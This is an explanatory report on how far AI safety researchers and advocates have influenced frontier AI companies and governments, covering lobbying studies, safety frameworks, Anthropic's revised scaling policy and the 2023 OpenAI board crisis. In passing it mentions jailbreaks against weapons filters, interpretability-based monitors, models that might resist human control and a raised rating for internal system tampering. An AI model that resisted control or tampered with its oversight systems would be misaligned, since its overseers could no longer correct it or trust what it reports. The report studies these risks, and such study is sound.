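# How much AI safety researchers and advocates have influenced companies and governments, and why it has not been more

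## Who seeks influence, over whom, and how influence can be measured

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, nonprofits, funders and advocates mainly concerned with severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. These harms range from AI-assisted pandemics and cyberattacks to loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals of their own and people can no longer stop them. For more than a decade, members of this network have tried to change what AI companies build and what governments require of them. People inside and outside the network disagree sharply about how much they have succeeded.

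### The community, the companies and the governments

The network grew out of a small circle that discussed the dangers of machine intelligence mostly online. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* brought those concerns to a mass readership. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the book also helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI. Much of the field's early money and talent came through effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to try to do as much good as possible. Former OpenAI employees later founded Anthropic, citing safety as a reason. The community has therefore always been partly inside the industry it hopes to restrain. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared the situation to one in which people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest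 oil companies, and said an observer might then suspect that something was going wrong.

Frontier companies train the most capable AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their executives and boards decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it. Several have published a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

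In government, legislatures pass laws, while presidents, ministers and agencies issue orders and enforce or neglect those laws. Some countries have an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and advises on their risks but usually cannot block a release. International bodies such as the OECD and the G7 mostly produce non-binding texts for states and companies. A policy seat is any formal role in these decisions, such as board member, official or member of an advisory body.

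Most of the AI safety community long preferred an insider strategy, which means working quietly with the people in charge, because they feared that publicity might start a race to build the systems they worried about. An outsider strategy means pressing decision-makers in public through media, protest and elections. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose founders did much to shape the original worry about AI, has recently adopted this strategy.

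### Two opposite complaints

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who co-founded the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), thinks the community has had far too little effect. He thinks companies don't take known precautions because nobody with power makes them, and officials don't act because most of them have never discussed catastrophic risk with anyone. He estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums had never had that conversation. Transformer also says "it's not working" of the years of closed-door work by well-connected experts.

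Critics in industry and the Trump administration think the AI safety community has too much influence. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has called efforts to communicate about AI risk "propaganda" funded by "unaccountable dark money". In October 2025 David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which policy serves a regulated industry or another special interest instead of the public.

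Both complaints could be true because they rest on different standards. Segerie compares the community's record with what he thinks it would take to prevent a disaster, while Andreessen compares it with the influence he thinks a small, privately funded group ought to have. Neither comparison measures how many decisions the community's work changed.

Similar complaints are common elsewhere. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, observed that nongovernmental organisations in European trade policy complain that they are weak and business is powerful, while business lobbyists complain that the organisations have the power. What either side says about its own influence is weak evidence, because both have a motive to play it down and exaggerate their rival's. A group that plays down its influence is less likely to provoke a counter-lobby, and a group that exaggerates its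 rival's influence may stir up a public backlash.

### Five stages of influence

Much of the disagreement about advocates' influence comes from treating five different achievements as one: getting a hearing, receiving a promise, seeing a rule adopted, seeing companies obey it, and having caused any of these.

Researchers and advocates have access when they can put their case to a decision-maker through a meeting, memo, testimony or advisory role. The best result of access is often agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems decision-makers think need a decision, before anyone has chosen an option. Agenda-setting is easier when an issue has high salience, meaning that it ranks high among the things people think about unprompted. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company makes to a government or the public and can break without legal penalty. A law is binding, but legislators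 may write it more narrowly than its supporters asked, and a later legislature may repeal it. In the United States, state laws also face preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. Whether companies obey a law depends on whether an agency has enough staff to check and is willing to impose fines.

In the strict sense, a group has influenced a decision if the decision would have been different without its efforts. Influence can be present or absent at every stage. A group can cause a hearing that leads nowhere, or get exactly the rule it wanted when that rule would have been adopted anyway.

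Suppose a small nonprofit wants AI companies to report serious safety incidents to the government within three days. Its director gets a forty-minute hearing with a minister's adviser, who takes notes. At a summit some months later, four companies make a loose promise to share incident reports where appropriate. Then an AI system exposes the medical records of a million people, newspapers cover the story for a week, and parliament passes a law that requires reports within fifteen days and protects employees who file them. The nonprofit now has a rule, with a weaker deadline than it asked for. Obedience is partial in the first year, when one company files thirty reports and another files none because it decided that nothing it saw was serious. The regulator has two inspectors and does not look into that decision.

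Knowing what the nonprofit caused requires knowing what the minister would have done without it. Perhaps her staff already had a draft bill with a thirty-day deadline and nothing about employees. In that case the draft and the leak explain why there is a law at all, and the nonprofit can claim credit for at most the fifteen days and the employee clause, and only if nobody else was asking for them. Influence can also be a change in probability. If the employee clause had a 20 percent chance of becoming law without the nonprofit and 50 percent with it, the nonprofit's effect was thirty percentage points, whether or not the clause passed. Nobody can observe both probabilities, because only one of the two cases happens.

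### The attribution problem

Influence is harder to measure in real cases than in this one, because the outside observer does not know about the draft bill. Dür lists other obstacles. Groups work through several channels at once, from private lobbying to election campaigns. A group that shaped a proposal before publication has no need to lobby afterwards, so it looks inactive. A group that lost may still have prevented a worse outcome.

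An exchange about CeSIA shows how these difficulties appear in AI policy. Segerie says about 70 percent of the group's work is invisible from outside because it consists of private memos and letters, each written for a single policymaker. In 2026 he published a defence of such work, which opened by listing major outcomes in AI governance and asking who had brought each about. He wrote that CeSIA had taken part in some of them. A commenter who works in the same French field replied that attribution was very hard here, that the outcomes seemed unlikely to have emerged from CeSIA's actions, and that Segerie should give more weight to his own admission that he often did not know.

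Segerie edited the text to concede that CeSIA had been absent from the vast majority of the rooms in question, and he narrowed his concrete claims to a few that outsiders can check or will soon be able to. These included specific amendments to the Hiroshima process, a G7 scheme under which AI companies answer a published list of questions about their practices. CeSIA had pressed for questions on whistleblower protection and on the thresholds at which a risk becomes unreasonable. Adding a question to a voluntary questionnaire is a real result, but it is weaker than a rule and doesn't show whether any company behaves differently.

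The commenter then said that poor work goes uncorrected when it is invisible, because it attracts no criticism and does not damage anyone's reputation. Better record-keeping would not solve this problem. In a government where three or four people matter, one clumsy group could ruin access for every other group without anyone finding out.

Another colleague suggested to Segerie that outside pressure may have created the conditions that allowed insiders to push at all, and he partly agreed. He also concedes that Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities caught officials' attention in 2026, may have done more for political awareness of cyber risk than all civil society groups together. When an event and a campaign push the same way, no one can tell how much the campaign contributed.

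Citation counts are also an imperfect measure of influence. One of Segerie's main measures of success is how often official documents adopt CeSIA's recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of the advocacy group ControlAI objects that officials adopt wording they already find acceptable, so a high count may show that the advocate has adapted to the officials. Influence is also hard to assign when several groups give the same advice. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI policy, has pointed out that independent testimony from many groups can add up to a credible body of expert opinion. If the absence of any single group would not have changed the result, then by the strict test none of them had influence, although together they may have decided it.

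Political scientists have three main ways of estimating influence, each with a different bias. Process tracing follows a single case from what a group wanted, through its meetings, to the final decision. It tends to underestimate influence because private conversations leave gaps in the record, and researchers may take a lack of evidence to mean there was no influence. Surveys ask groups, their peers or outside experts who is influential, so they measure reputation. Preference attainment compares what a group asked for with what the government did. It captures secret lobbying because the result is public, but it tends to overestimate influence because it also credits groups that were just lucky. *Structural lobbying power* (2026), based on a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic, extends the comparison to organisations that got some of what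 they wanted while hardly lobbying.

The choice of method can reverse a finding. Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021), in *Lobbying Influence*, applied the different measures to the same field, Swiss energy policy. In usable survey responses, 312 organisations rated their own influence on a six-point scale and named others they thought influential. To measure preference attainment, the researchers compared written submissions on two major bills with what parliament finally agreed on 44 items. Organisations with larger political budgets rated themselves as more influential, and their peers agreed, but they tended to get less of what they wanted on the bills. A rich organisation may lose most of its points and still have prevented a worse bill, so the result does not necessarily mean that spending more reduces influence. But an organisation's reputation for power, of the kind Andreessen ascribes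 to AI safety advocates, can differ from its actual results.

### How often advocacy of any kind succeeds

Judging whether a group's influence is small requires a benchmark. The best available one is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), which followed 98 issues in Washington from 1999 onwards. Earlier studies had mostly looked at famous fights or bills that reached a vote. To avoid that bias, the researchers sampled organisations from federal lobbying disclosure reports, weighted towards the more active ones, and asked a lobbyist at each which federal issue they had worked on most recently. The issues ranged from trade with China to payment rates for social workers in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, identified 214 competing sides, and checked what had happened on each issue after two years and again after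 four.

| Outcome, by number of issues | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change in policy | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

After four years, policy had not changed at all on about six in ten issues. Advocates for change were responsible for at most the other four in ten, since some of those policies would have changed anyway.

Baumgartner and colleagues found that an organisation's resources predicted little about its success. They measured lobbying budgets, campaign donations, staff, membership and the number of former officials on the payroll, and no correlation with success reached 0.10, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction. Resources were hardly more predictive when whole sides were compared, since the better-resourced side won between 45 and 56 percent of the time, depending on the resource. One reason is that a strong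 push for change brings out strong opponents. Another is that rich and poor groups often ally, and all members of a side share its result. One side was far richer than the other in only 19 of 98 contests. In twelve of these the richer side wanted change, and it got change five times. In the other seven the richer side was defending existing policy, and it succeeded six times.

Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests that even if total spending cancels out, the positions of a few entrenched groups at the top may still affect which policies pass. Baumgartner's team had looked for a similar effect using *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbying organisations, and found that having such allies made no difference to a side's success. The two results are compatible if the top groups' advantage lies in rules they won long ago.

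Defenders of existing policy have an advantage for several reasons. Attention is the scarcest thing in Washington, and many proposals fail because nobody important has time for them. Defenders need only raise doubts about cost and side effects, and people react more strongly to possible losses than to possible gains. The officials who control the agenda often helped write the existing policy. Each issue has a community of specialists who already know the arguments, so a new framing or study seldom changes their minds. Existing policy also reflects the strength of the groups that fought over it before.

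Whether the president's administration defended existing policy mattered far more than money. With other factors held constant, a side seeking change had an estimated 24 percent chance of winning some change within two years when the administration was not defending existing policy, and a 6 percent chance when it was. This helps to explain why a well-placed official can help an advocate more than a large budget, and why a change of government can undo years of work.

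These figures fit AI policy only roughly. A reviewer for the Cato Institute noted that the sample centred on Congress, and that interest groups may fare differently in agencies, where they face fewer rivals. The study also did not cover decisions inside companies. Still, defenders of the status quo have the same advantage in AI policy. Where few binding rules on advanced AI exist, a company that opposes such rules gets what it wants if nothing happens, while safety advocates have to win attention, then allies, then votes. Once a state has passed an AI law, the advantage shifts to the advocates, because a company that wants Congress to override the law has to overcome the same inertia.

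## What companies adopted from safety research, and which promises they kept

Safety researchers who want to change a company's practices need to persuade only a few managers to spend staff time and computing power on their ideas, while lobbyists in Washington need a majority in Congress. Frontier companies have adopted much of what these researchers invented, but unevenly. One explanation is that companies adopt safety work when it also improves or protects their products. If so, the AI safety community has a lot of influence where its aims match the companies' and little where they conflict.

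### Methods that spread

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is probably the most widely used method to come out of safety research. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to train AI systems to pursue goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. If the clips score a and b, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ), so equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of two points means about 88 percent. The system then learns to behave in ways that earn high scores. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took a person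 less than an hour.

OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 its testers preferred answers from a small model trained this way to those from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Late that year the company used the method in ChatGPT. The researchers had developed it years before chatbots had a mass market, so companies probably got it sooner than they otherwise would have. It is less clear whether this lowered the risk, because the method also made language models useful enough to sell to millions of people.

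Testing for dangerous capabilities helps sales less. Testers give a model parts of a harmful task, such as planning how to produce a pathogen or breaking into a network, and judge how much the model would help an attacker. The tests cost a company little compared with training, and they reduce the chance of a scandal after release. They are also easy to accept because their results seldom force a decision. According to Anthropic (2026), its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

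Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological weapons are hard to explain as a way to improve its products. The filters are classifiers, separate models that read what users type and what the main model answers, and block dangerous content. They use computing power, they sometimes block legitimate customers, and Anthropic has to run them on its partners' platforms as well as its own. Holden Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company would not have made its models this resistant to jailbreaks (tricks that get around safeguards) without a written policy that required it. Many departments had to cooperate, and most had other priorities. Karnofsky helped invent that kind of policy and then worked on it at Anthropic, so he has a motive to credit it. But he also says he is unsure whether the filters were worth the effort, and he would be less likely to volunteer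 that if he were defending his own record.

Anthropic also uses interpretability research, in which researchers examine a model's internal activity to try to work out what it is computing. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey wrote about the priorities of the company's interpretability team and reported that Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools that translate this activity into text. They are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team, which once hoped to explain neural networks completely, now concentrates on safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months.

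Companies readily adopt methods that make models more useful. They will also adopt some that don't, if the drawbacks are tolerable and someone has the authority to insist, so product value explains only part of what they adopt.

### Safetywashing

A company's adoption of safety research can look like influence when it is not. Richard Ren and colleagues named this problem in *Safetywashing* (2024), where they tested whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. They combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning into a single capability score, weighting the tests to separate the models as much as possible. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. Many matched closely, including well-known tests of truthfulness and moral judgement. Tests of social bias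 had a much weaker relation to capability, and on a test of hazardous knowledge the more capable models looked more dangerous.

A company that reports a better score on a benchmark of the first kind may only be showing that its model got smarter. If so, the improvement would have come without any safety effort and is not evidence of safety researchers' influence. But a truthful model is better than an untruthful one, whatever the cause, and a correlation across many models does not show how a particular training method affects any one of them.

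Companies can also use real safety work to hold off regulation. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) describe two claims that support each other. Companies present their tests as rigorous, which suggests that governments can rely on voluntary promises tied to the results. They also call the science of testing immature, which suggests that governments should pay for more research before writing binding rules. That research then makes the tests look more rigorous. OpenAI called risk evaluation "nascent" in a 2023 response to a request for comment. In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the field's "nascency" as a reason not to make SB 1047, a California safety bill, too prescriptive. Yew and Judge compare the tactic to backburning, in which firefighters light a controlled fire to stop a wildfire. They also point to the agencies that rated bonds for banks and had an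 incentive to be generous because the banks paid them.

They show what companies asked for and, in some cases, that lawmakers granted it, but they do not argue that the safety techniques fail. Google, for example, requested an exemption for open-source software in the EU's AI Act, and lawmakers included one. Like other evidence from preference attainment, which compares what a group wanted with what it got, this does not rule out that Google was only lucky.

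Since 2024, California, New York and the EU have started to require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic counts this among the successes of its own voluntary policy. Karnofsky's explanation is that, in his experience, officials care enormously about whether a practice is feasible without slowing the industry, so they can much more easily require what companies already do than what none of them does. Voluntary practice can therefore give lawmakers a starting point but also limit how far they go. Karnofsky concedes that no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause under set conditions.

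Early supporters of voluntary frameworks warned that they were not enough. Paul Christiano, one of those supporters, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that these frameworks could reduce risk dramatically if they were good enough, but that voluntary adoption was no substitute for regulation.

### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, a company describes a harm, such as a person with an undergraduate science degree making a biological weapon with a model's help. It then sets a capability threshold, the point at which a model would significantly help such a person. Before releasing a model, the company tests it against that threshold. If the company cannot show that the model is below the threshold, it must have certain safeguards in place. In the strictest version, it delays training or release until those safeguards are ready.

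Anthropic went through these steps in May 2025. It could no longer make a good enough case that its models were below the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, so it activated measures called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These included the filters described above and better protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere. One measure limited how fast data could leave the company's systems. Karnofsky thinks the weapons filters were a partial success and the security work had mixed results. Staff disagreed over whether ASL-3 required protection against sophisticated insiders, and he worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have made the company safer in general.

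The idea of publishing a safety framework began outside the companies. In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR to develop it and pitch it to AI developers. They expected companies that published a standard to work hard on safeguards, because falling short of it would be embarrassing. They also hoped that regulators could later turn common practice into law, and that testing against agreed thresholds would produce more consensus about the risks. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months.

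This is one of the clearest cases of a company adopting an idea from the AI safety community, but the community had close ties to Anthropic. When Karnofsky promoted the policies in *We're Not Ready* (2023), he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. An adviser without such ties might have had more trouble being heard. Anthropic's example also does not fully explain why its rivals followed, since governments were asking for similar things at the time.

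At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They said they would name the thresholds at which risks became intolerable and, in the extreme case, would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. A year after the deadline, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) counted 12 companies with such frameworks, including Anthropic, so at least four of the original 16 had still not published one.

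### Scoring the promises of 2023

A year before Seoul, the White House had obtained promises that outsiders can check in more detail. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. They made eight commitments, including to let outsiders attack their models to find flaws, share information about risks, protect model weights, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept these commitments.

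Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, keeping close to the original wording. They searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored the 16 companies on every item, agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed it had met the item.

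OpenAI came first, meeting 25 of the 30 items, or 83 percent. It lost points because the researchers found no adequate public evidence of a programme to detect insider threats, of reports on its models' limitations and appropriate uses, of an empowered trust and safety team, or of efforts to help citizens understand AI. Apple came last with 13 percent, and the average was 53 percent.

| Item | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
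|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information on risks through a forum | 7 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Test for all the risks named in the commitments | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

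The pattern mostly fits the idea that companies do what helps their products. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which also advertises the models, and Wang and colleagues note that the market rewards this. The promise to join a forum took little effort to keep, since membership of a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute was enough. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the institute test their models directly.

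Companies scored lowest on their commitment to protect model weights. It had three items, so the 16 companies could earn 48 points in total. Eleven companies earned none, and no company earned all three. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each, which leaves one each for Google and Amazon. The total is eight points out of 48, or 17 percent. The study's results section also gives an average of 22.9 percent, which does not fit these counts. The low score here may mostly reflect secrecy, because companies have a commercial reason to protect their weights, and explaining their defences in detail helps thieves.

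Other scores are probably too generous. Companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound if they made no models that produce them. Every item also has equal weight, so a tool for recognising such images counts as much as a programme against insider theft. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

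A score of 53 percent is also weak evidence of what the White House achieved. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight 45 percent. The researchers suspect that the early signatories already worked in ways that suited the commitments. If so, they signed because they were compliant. To measure the effect of signing, companies would have to report what they changed because of their promise, as Wang and colleagues recommend.

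Two nonprofits grade companies on safety more broadly. SaferAI rates how well AI companies manage risk, and its highest overall score as of mid-2026 was Anthropic's 35 percent. A company that copied the best practices in the industry would score 59 percent. Anthropic could therefore gain 24 percentage points by adopting methods its competitors already use, but the remaining 41 would require practices that no rated company follows to the required standard. In its December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute gave its best grade, a C+, to Anthropic and OpenAI. No company got better than a D for its plans to control AI systems that could threaten human survival. The institute also campaigns against the race to build such systems, so its grades reflect a demanding view of what safety requires.

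### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Until 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained the most demanding promise of any frontier company. Anthropic had described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, the company published a new version of the policy without that commitment.

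Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3, whatever its rivals do. It turns more demanding earlier promises, such as security strong enough to stop most states from stealing model weights, into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot follow alone. The company promises to delay development or deployment in only two situations, both involving models that could greatly speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and it must then match their standard.

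Anthropic replaced the old promise with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding safety goals, and the company will publicly grade its progress on them. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from the company's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why it went ahead with them. Outside experts must review a report only if it both covers a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one and omits information needed to judge the risk.

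Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Anthropic also found the thresholds less clear than it had expected. It had hoped that crossing one would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the tests could not settle whether a model was dangerous, so its case was weak. US policy had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards at the higher levels also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had described its top level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

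Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds a reason from inside the company. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to slow down or stop once it declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models had not crossed them. The rule was meant to make the company cautious but had given it a reason to underestimate the danger, though he does not think its decisions were unreasonable. He also denies that a voluntary pause was ever a core goal, though in 2023 Christiano had listed a higher chance of a pause among the benefits of such policies. A reader commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed to an earlier essay that defined if-then commitments to include delaying a model if the safeguards were not ready. The essay also warned that responsible companies might keep such promises while others did not.

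Many critics accepted that Anthropic could not have kept the promise, but objected that it had let people rely on it. Mowshowitz (2026) gives the evidence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of AI companies within the AI safety community, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had earlier told a doubter that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that anyone who missed them had not read the policy. Habryka argues that such assurances led people to tolerate Anthropic's work when they would otherwise have opposed it. He thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should never have published it.

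Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gives little weight to Anthropic's new commitments because he sees the change as part of a pattern. Many people had earlier understood that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, and some chose jobs or gave support on that basis. Anthropic later built some of the most capable models in the world, and its defenders said it had never promised otherwise. Mowshowitz does think that announcing the change early was more honest than quietly breaking the promise before a release.

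Anthropic's defenders reply that the policy always allowed revision and had an escape clause. How well this answers the critics depends on the version of the policy. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was likely to cause imminent global catastrophe. From October 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided Anthropic also acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to act. People who relied on the 2023 version therefore had good reason to think the promise was nearly unconditional, more so than those who read the 2024 version. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding commitment, and that Anthropic is responsible for this.

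The deeper disagreement is about whether a promise is useful if the company would probably not keep it. In an analysis published by the research institute GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund say they first disliked the change but came to support it on balance. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also thought that if Anthropic had left the promise in place and then used the escape clause, it would have been tempted to argue that its models added little to the danger even when they added a lot. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a clear promise attracts attention from the press and perhaps from regulators, while admitting a high risk in a Risk Report and defending the release there would cause much less alarm. They also think that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should push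 harder for it than it has.

Anthropic kept its promise to add safeguards at ASL-3, and Karnofsky says it would not otherwise have built them to the same standard. Its promise to pause had not been tested when the company gave it up. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Safety researchers had persuaded the company to accept some burdens, but not to fall behind its competitors.

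### What the frameworks became

OpenAI had loosened its promises earlier, in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would announce any adjustment. The revision also dropped persuasion from the list of capabilities for which a high score triggers safeguards, leaving biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind instead expanded its Frontier Safety Framework that September. It added a threshold for harmful manipulation, widened its treatment of models that might resist human control, and extended its safety reviews to some models it uses only internally.

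Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return. The record since then is mixed. In November 2026 OpenAI described new requirements for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, and for reviews at each step from research to staff use to release. Karnofsky had predicted that no frontier company would pause for long because of such a policy. OpenAI did pause training for eleven days that autumn, but this followed an incident and was not because a model had crossed a published threshold.

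Anthropic has kept revising its own policy, issuing three more versions by the end of May 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Changing thresholds this often can help a company respond to new evidence, but it can also let the company avoid crossing them. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the company raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" in the same report, citing recent security incidents involving its models. It also revealed two unreleased models more capable than Mythos 5, its strongest until then, and said its staff were using one of them heavily. The old policy did not require regular public reports like this on internal models.

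The Roadmap has produced at least one result. Anthropic had given itself until January 2027 to become at least as good at finding weaknesses in its weapons filters as all the outsiders it pays to find them through its bug bounty programme. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met this goal on 6 October with an automated system. Anthropic chose the goal, designed the comparison and graded the result itself. The success fits Karnofsky's view that ambitious but achievable targets get more done than very strict ones. It also shows the limits of that approach, because a company that picks achievable goals will rarely pick one that stops it from releasing a model.

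On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). His essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also proposed principles for AI legislation. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy shortly before its planned stock market listing.

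Nine months later, the company thus voluntarily did part of what it had said it could not promise to do alone. The Future of Life Institute had condemned it that same month for racing to build AI that improves itself. Pressure from advocates, the company's own tests and the coming listing may each have contributed to the decision. In April, Mowshowitz had pledged to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. Halting general release delays income from new models but does not by itself stop a company from training them or using them internally.

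## Board seats, safety teams and staff warnings inside companies

Executives decided whether Anthropic would keep its promise to pause. People who worry about AI risk have long wanted a say in such decisions from inside the companies. Some have sat on a board, others have led research teams or warned their managers as ordinary employees, and since autumn 2026 a few have worked in company offices as outside evaluators. Their formal powers range from a vote on whether to dismiss the chief executive to none beyond being heard.

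### The 2017 grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a leading funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years. OpenAI was a small nonprofit whose founders had announced $1 billion in pledges, so it did not badly need the money. Open Philanthropy wrote at the time that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he had one vote. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he was engaged to the sister of Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, and shared a house with Amodei and Paul Christiano.

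During Karnofsky's four years on the board, OpenAI published a charter promising to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building human-level AI. It also created a profit-making arm under the nonprofit's control and took $1 billion from Microsoft. No public record shows whether any of these decisions would have been different without him. Some people in the AI safety community think the grant did harm because it gave the community's endorsement to a company that went on to speed up the AI race. Open Philanthropy's financial leverage also shrank quickly, since Microsoft's first investment was more than thirty times as large as the grant.

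Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, became a director that September. The AI safety community therefore still had a member on the board when it fired Sam Altman in November 2023.

### Five days in November 2023

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company that made ChatGPT. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, but neither it nor any other investor had a vote on the board. Three of the nine directors left that year, and the board did not replace them. The remaining six were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Toner. McCauley and Toner both had ties to effective altruism.

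That autumn Sutskever sent D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, according to Sutskever's 2025 testimony in a lawsuit. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. On Friday 17 November the four directors voted to dismiss Altman and to remove Brockman as chair. They made Murati interim chief executive and announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, telling Microsoft only minutes before the public. Brockman resigned the same day. The dismissal depended partly on three empty board seats, because four votes were a majority of six directors but would not have been a majority of nine.

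Over the weekend investors and senior staff pressed the directors to take Altman back. On Sunday night the directors replaced Murati, who wanted him to return, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Hours later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to Altman's return. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, the software executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers.

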